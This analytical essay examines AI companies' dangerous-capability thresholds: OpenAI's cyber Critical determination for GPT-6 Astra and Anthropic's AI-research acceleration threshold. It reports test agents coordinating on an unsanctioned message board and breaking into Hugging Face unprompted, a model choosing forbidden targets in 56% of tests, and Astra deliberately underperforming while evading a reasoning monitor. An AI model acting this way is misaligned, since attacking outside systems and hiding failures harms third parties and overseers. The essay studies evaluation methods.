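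A limited computing budget can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and results were still improving at that limit. On the shorter tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under that cap, and all six without it.

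### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold, but it gave no scores. Several further results had appeared by 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model met the threshold.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working exploits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), contamination may have inflated this score. On one item, Astra could not exploit the flaw it was given, so it recalled a different published flaw and used that. OpenAI then tested Astra on 20 flaws that became public after its training data ends. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and also discovered two unknown flaws.

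Even an uncontaminated score on known flaws would not show whether Astra meets the first Critical condition, which concerns unknown flaws. The evidence that fits that wording best comes from two expert-led tests on a widely used browser and the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI's experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not give Astra any ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in both targets and built working exploits, taking less than 12 hours for the operating system and 29 hours for the browser. The experts then discovered that the browser version under attack lacked some of its normal protections. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

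That request was a small human intervention, though it contained no technical help. A bigger difficulty is that two targets may not count as "many". Irregular's tests provide some of the missing evidence. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included finding previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a *fully* hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

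OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI also gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet, so Astra's failures in Irregular's tests don't disprove OpenAI's results. It seems well established that Astra can break into some hardened systems without expert help. Whether it can break into "many" is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI's view that it can seems reasonable given how varied the successes were.

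### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a few weeks before the first announcement about Astra, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit known flaws (Axios, *Second OpenAI agent incident tied to cybersecurity testing benchmark*, 2026). The experiments used several models, but not Astra. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and what OpenAI (2026) describes as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release.

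METR (2026) and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the incident with access to OpenAI's records. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Redwood Research reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 attacked Hugging Face.

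AISI had already shown that models could take over a simulated network when instructed to. The July incident showed that agents could get into a real company's systems and coordinate in large numbers, through actions OpenAI said "no human directed". An ExploitGym score would not have revealed this. As OpenAI now runs the benchmark, an agent gets credit only for exploiting the intended flaw in the assigned target.

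The incident is weaker evidence about hardened targets. The agents also entered systems belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief told Axios that the customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet. After the break-in, OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, not Critical. One company is not "many", but the second Critical condition doesn't require many, so it matters whether Hugging Face counts as hardened and the strategy as novel.

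A break-in also doesn't show how often an agent would succeed. Suppose that 20,000 agents each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into some outside company. At least one would succeed about 86% of the time, although any single agent would almost always fail. Dividing the 700 attackers by the number of agents gives the share that attacked, not the share that could have succeeded. The agents also weren't independent. Once one shared a useful discovery, hundreds could repeat it, so for statistical purposes the 700 may be closer to one independent attempt than to 700.

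The success rate of a single agent may be the wrong quantity, since a well-funded attacker could also launch thousands. But to estimate how often a large group of agents succeeds, researchers would need many separate groups, a representative sample of targets, and a count of failures. The public heard about this case because the attack succeeded, and agents may have tried other targets without anyone noticing.

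### Whether the tests had forecast it

Based on its tests, OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and the definition of High includes automated operations against reasonably hardened targets. Taken literally, the rating was a broad warning that the model could break into a company.

The rating did not indicate that agents would do so during a test. The most specific warning came from ordinary security monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which OpenAI's staff traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop. GPT-5.3-Codex had also departed from the intended route in two of its February tests, but OpenAI reported this mainly as a sign of skill.

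### What a model can do and what it does

The thresholds concern capability, but the break-in also reflects disposition, meaning what a model tends to do without being asked. An equally skilled agent that kept to its assigned task would not have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI's capability tests would have given it the same rating.

OpenAI later tested disposition separately by adding a tempting but forbidden target to the security systems surrounding the hardest ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI reports that, in these simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol went for the forbidden target in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Both models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Astra was the more capable model, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more disposed to pursue forbidden targets. The result didn't affect the Critical verdict, and it shouldn't have, because a malicious user could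 still direct a well-behaved model at a target if the safeguards failed.

OpenAI designed the test after the incident, and a model may behave well because it recognises a test, so the finding of zero attempts offers limited reassurance. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. A small sample can also miss rare attempts. For example, zero attempts in 100 tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, or 600 of 20,000 agents.

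A model can also score below its capability if it is disposed to underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. These results aren't evidence that Astra would underperform without being told to. The possibility of deliberate underperformance doesn't weaken the Critical verdict, since a model can't produce a working exploit by holding back.

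## Thresholds for AI that automates AI research

AI companies also set thresholds for models that could carry out or speed up AI research. The fear is recursive self-improvement, in which better models help build still better ones. Every other dangerous capability would then arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare safeguards. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic disclosed that it had met this threshold. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because the filing concerns where Anthropic expects its research to go, while the earlier statement concerns a single model.

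### Substitution or acceleration

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic can reach the threshold by substitution or by acceleration. Substitution means that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Acceleration has several conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research.
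- The new rate is also twice the fastest it has seen without such contributions, over at least three generations of models.
- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Substitution is a capability in Harding and Sharadin's sense, since it concerns what the models would succeed at if they tried. Acceleration describes what happens at a company over a period of time. The same model might double the pace at one company but not at another that has fewer computers or delegates less work, so it is awkward to ask whether Mythos 5.2 itself has met the threshold.

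### Why doubling productivity is not enough

Anthropic illustrates a doubled rate with a baseline year in which training compute grows threefold and methods become three times as efficient. Together these give a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because growth multiplies, the result is

(3 × 3)² = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

If AI speeds up research but not the supply of chips, compute still grows only threefold. Methods then have to become 27 times as efficient (81 ÷ 3), which requires three years of ordinary progress in one year.

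Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve much less. Researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and they tend to find the easy improvements first. If, for illustration, the rate of progress in methods grows with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity gives 1.41 years of progress in methods per year. Efficiency then rises 4.7-fold instead of threefold. With threefold growth in compute, the total gain is about 14-fold, or 1.2 times the baseline rate. Productivity would have to rise ninefold for the total to reach 81-fold.

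The February 2026 version of the policy described AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, published in April, Anthropic specified the rate of progress and called this a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. Anthropic may have always meant the rate of progress, but in the example above, that reading requires a ninefold gain in productivity to cross the threshold, while the other requires a twofold gain.

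Version 3.1 (Anthropic) still compared progress only with the rate expected without AI. Under that test, progress would count as doubled if AI tools kept it steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its previous rate. In July, Anthropic added the comparison with past progress to exclude this case, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What the wording gains and costs

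This threshold is met when models do so much of the research that capabilities improve twice as fast. By then, the process that people fear has already begun, so the property is much closer to the harm than it is in virology, where a model can pass a test without bringing anyone closer to a weapon.

Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Estimating it requires separating the effect of AI from the effects of hiring, new data and lucky discoveries. Progress in "aggregate capabilities" has no natural unit, so in practice Anthropic measures it with a benchmark index, which has many of the problems of benchmarks. A trend in scores also becomes visible only after researchers have built the better models.

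An earlier threshold would have given more warning. In March 2025, Anthropic adopted one for models that could fully automate entry-level AI research. In principle, a tester could check this by giving a model a junior researcher's work. But when Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, it acknowledged that confidently ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with one that had no entry-level threshold.

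METR found similar problems in Anthropic's risk report that month. The report argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but METR (2026) judged that it did not adequately support this conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* warned that staff surveys rarely yield calibrated answers easily, and objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could accelerate research before automating all of it. The acceleration route addresses the second objection but doesn't restore the early warning. Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that adding earlier, more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

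### Four indicators that seem to conflict

By September 2026, Anthropic had published several figures about how much its models contribute to its research:

| Indicator | What it records |
|---|---|
| A 52-fold speed-up on one training-code task | How much faster a program runs after a model has improved it |
| Over 80% of merged code written by Claude (May) | Who wrote the code that Anthropic accepted |
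| Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development work (August) | How Anthropic's own models rate Claude's role in work that people supervise |
| No sustained twofold acceleration (Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September) | The pace at which capabilities improve |

All four can be true, because the first three describe parts of the research process and the last describes its result. The 52-fold figure is the narrowest, since it applies to one task with a clear score and depends on how slow the original program was.

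The share of code written by Claude says little about time saved. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ [(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*].

If writing code takes 40% of researchers' time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.56 times as fast. Even if writing code took no time, the job would be only 1.67 times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them and interpret the results. If Claude took over 26% of the existing work completely, and people spent the saved time on the other 74%, they would get through about 35% more work. These are gains in productivity, and progress would probably speed up by less.

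The 26% is also hard to interpret. The figure was under 1% in February, and a rise that large probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic works. But a model may overrate the contribution of a similar model, and a model can "lead" a piece of work without finishing it faster or better than a person would. People who know the projects could check the ratings by rating a sample of the work themselves, ideally without seeing the models' ratings first.

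Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the company. Even if the staff are right about their own productivity, the best outside estimate of Anthropic's progress is only about twice the earlier rate.

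### METR's estimate from inside the company

That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, conducted about 15 interviews and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

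METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR's main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

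The interval understates the uncertainty. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, on which models may be improving unusually fast. Progress in the baseline years may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster.

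METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not account for how long it had lasted.

Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read her colleagues' findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The point estimates don't clearly support her, because the threshold is progress twice as fast as it would be without AI, and not twice as fast as last year. If the rate is 1.9 times last year's and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be 1.18 times last year's. Anthropic would then be progressing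 about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, the rate would have to reach about 2.7 times last year's to meet the threshold. That is within METR's range, so she may be right.

### "Less than a factor of 2"

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic could no longer rely much on task-based tests because its best ones had saturated, as rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

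The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

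The uncertainty is so large that a figure of 1.97 is no real evidence that the rate is below two. "Less than a factor of 2" accurately described the estimate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested.

By November, Anthropic had stopped waiting for the trend to become clear and told investors that it had determined the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Relying on expectations is a sensible way to avoid acting too late, particularly as Anthropic had admitted eight days earlier that it had recognised a past acceleration only after it happened.

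But relying on expectation makes the determination harder to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It had also redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, and he promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy. The danger he describes is real, but until that report appears, outsiders have to take the determination largely on trust.

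### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. This standard resembles Anthropic's abandoned entry-level threshold but is probably easier to meet, since a junior researcher's job also includes poorly defined tasks.

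Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successes on tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Human interns need help too, so this doesn't refute the claim, but a success with help is weak evidence of what the system can do alone. Its value also depends on how much time the helper spent. On a six-hour task, the system saves most of the work if a researcher helps for one hour, but very little if the help takes five.

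The intern is not one of the levels in OpenAI's safety framework. In the 2025 version, a model counts as High for self-improvement if its effect, relative to 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It counts as Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024. The speed test for Critical describes the outcome directly, like Anthropic's acceleration route, but it requires a fivefold rate and months of evidence, so it would be met much later.

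### Asking the original authors

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could do more than well-defined tasks. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 were given the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering and wrote a paper on each question, but the original authors rejected both. A repeat with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions gave similar results.

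The questions were unpublished, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The authors knew the problems well enough to notice mistakes that a general reviewer might miss, but they may also have favoured their own approach. NeurIPS rejects most submissions, so two rejections mean little without a human baseline, such as papers by other researchers given the same questions and time. METR used such a baseline when it asked maintainers to judge software patches.

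The result is still some evidence against substitution, which would require models to handle whole projects, not just the code. Anthropic likewise reports that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to replacing its researchers. But the study isn't evidence against acceleration, because a model that can't produce an acceptable paper may still save its users weeks of engineering. Anthropic's staff told METR that progress comes mainly from people working with AI assistance, and that there are some signs fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

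### What an independent measure would need

An outside evaluator would need results for unreleased models, with the dates when their training finished. From the public models alone, one can argue that capabilities jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise improved at the old rate. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 estimated the acceleration at 1.7, and the estimate rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. The evaluator should also fix the baseline period and the method of analysis beforehand, since these choices can determine whether the result is above or below two.

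The tasks would have to be private, too hard for the best models to get full marks, and not limited to problems a program can mark. Some could be open research questions, with experts judging human and AI work without knowing which is which. If the benchmark index doubled its rate of growth while performance on these questions barely changed, the acceleration might be limited to tasks that are easy to check.

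Anthropic could look for the cause by randomly assigning some research teams the newest internal model and others an older one for a few months, while keeping their staff and computing budgets equal. This experiment would give much better evidence than a survey. It would still miss part of the effect, because teams share code and discoveries, and a team's output is not the same as the company's rate of progress. It would also slow down the teams using the older model, which a company competing with other developers may not accept.

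Finally, the evaluator would need the right to publish enough evidence for others to check. If immediate publication would help competitors, the company could give the evaluator dated forecasts and release them a year later. Outsiders could then see whether the expected acceleration had happened, though too late to influence the original decision.
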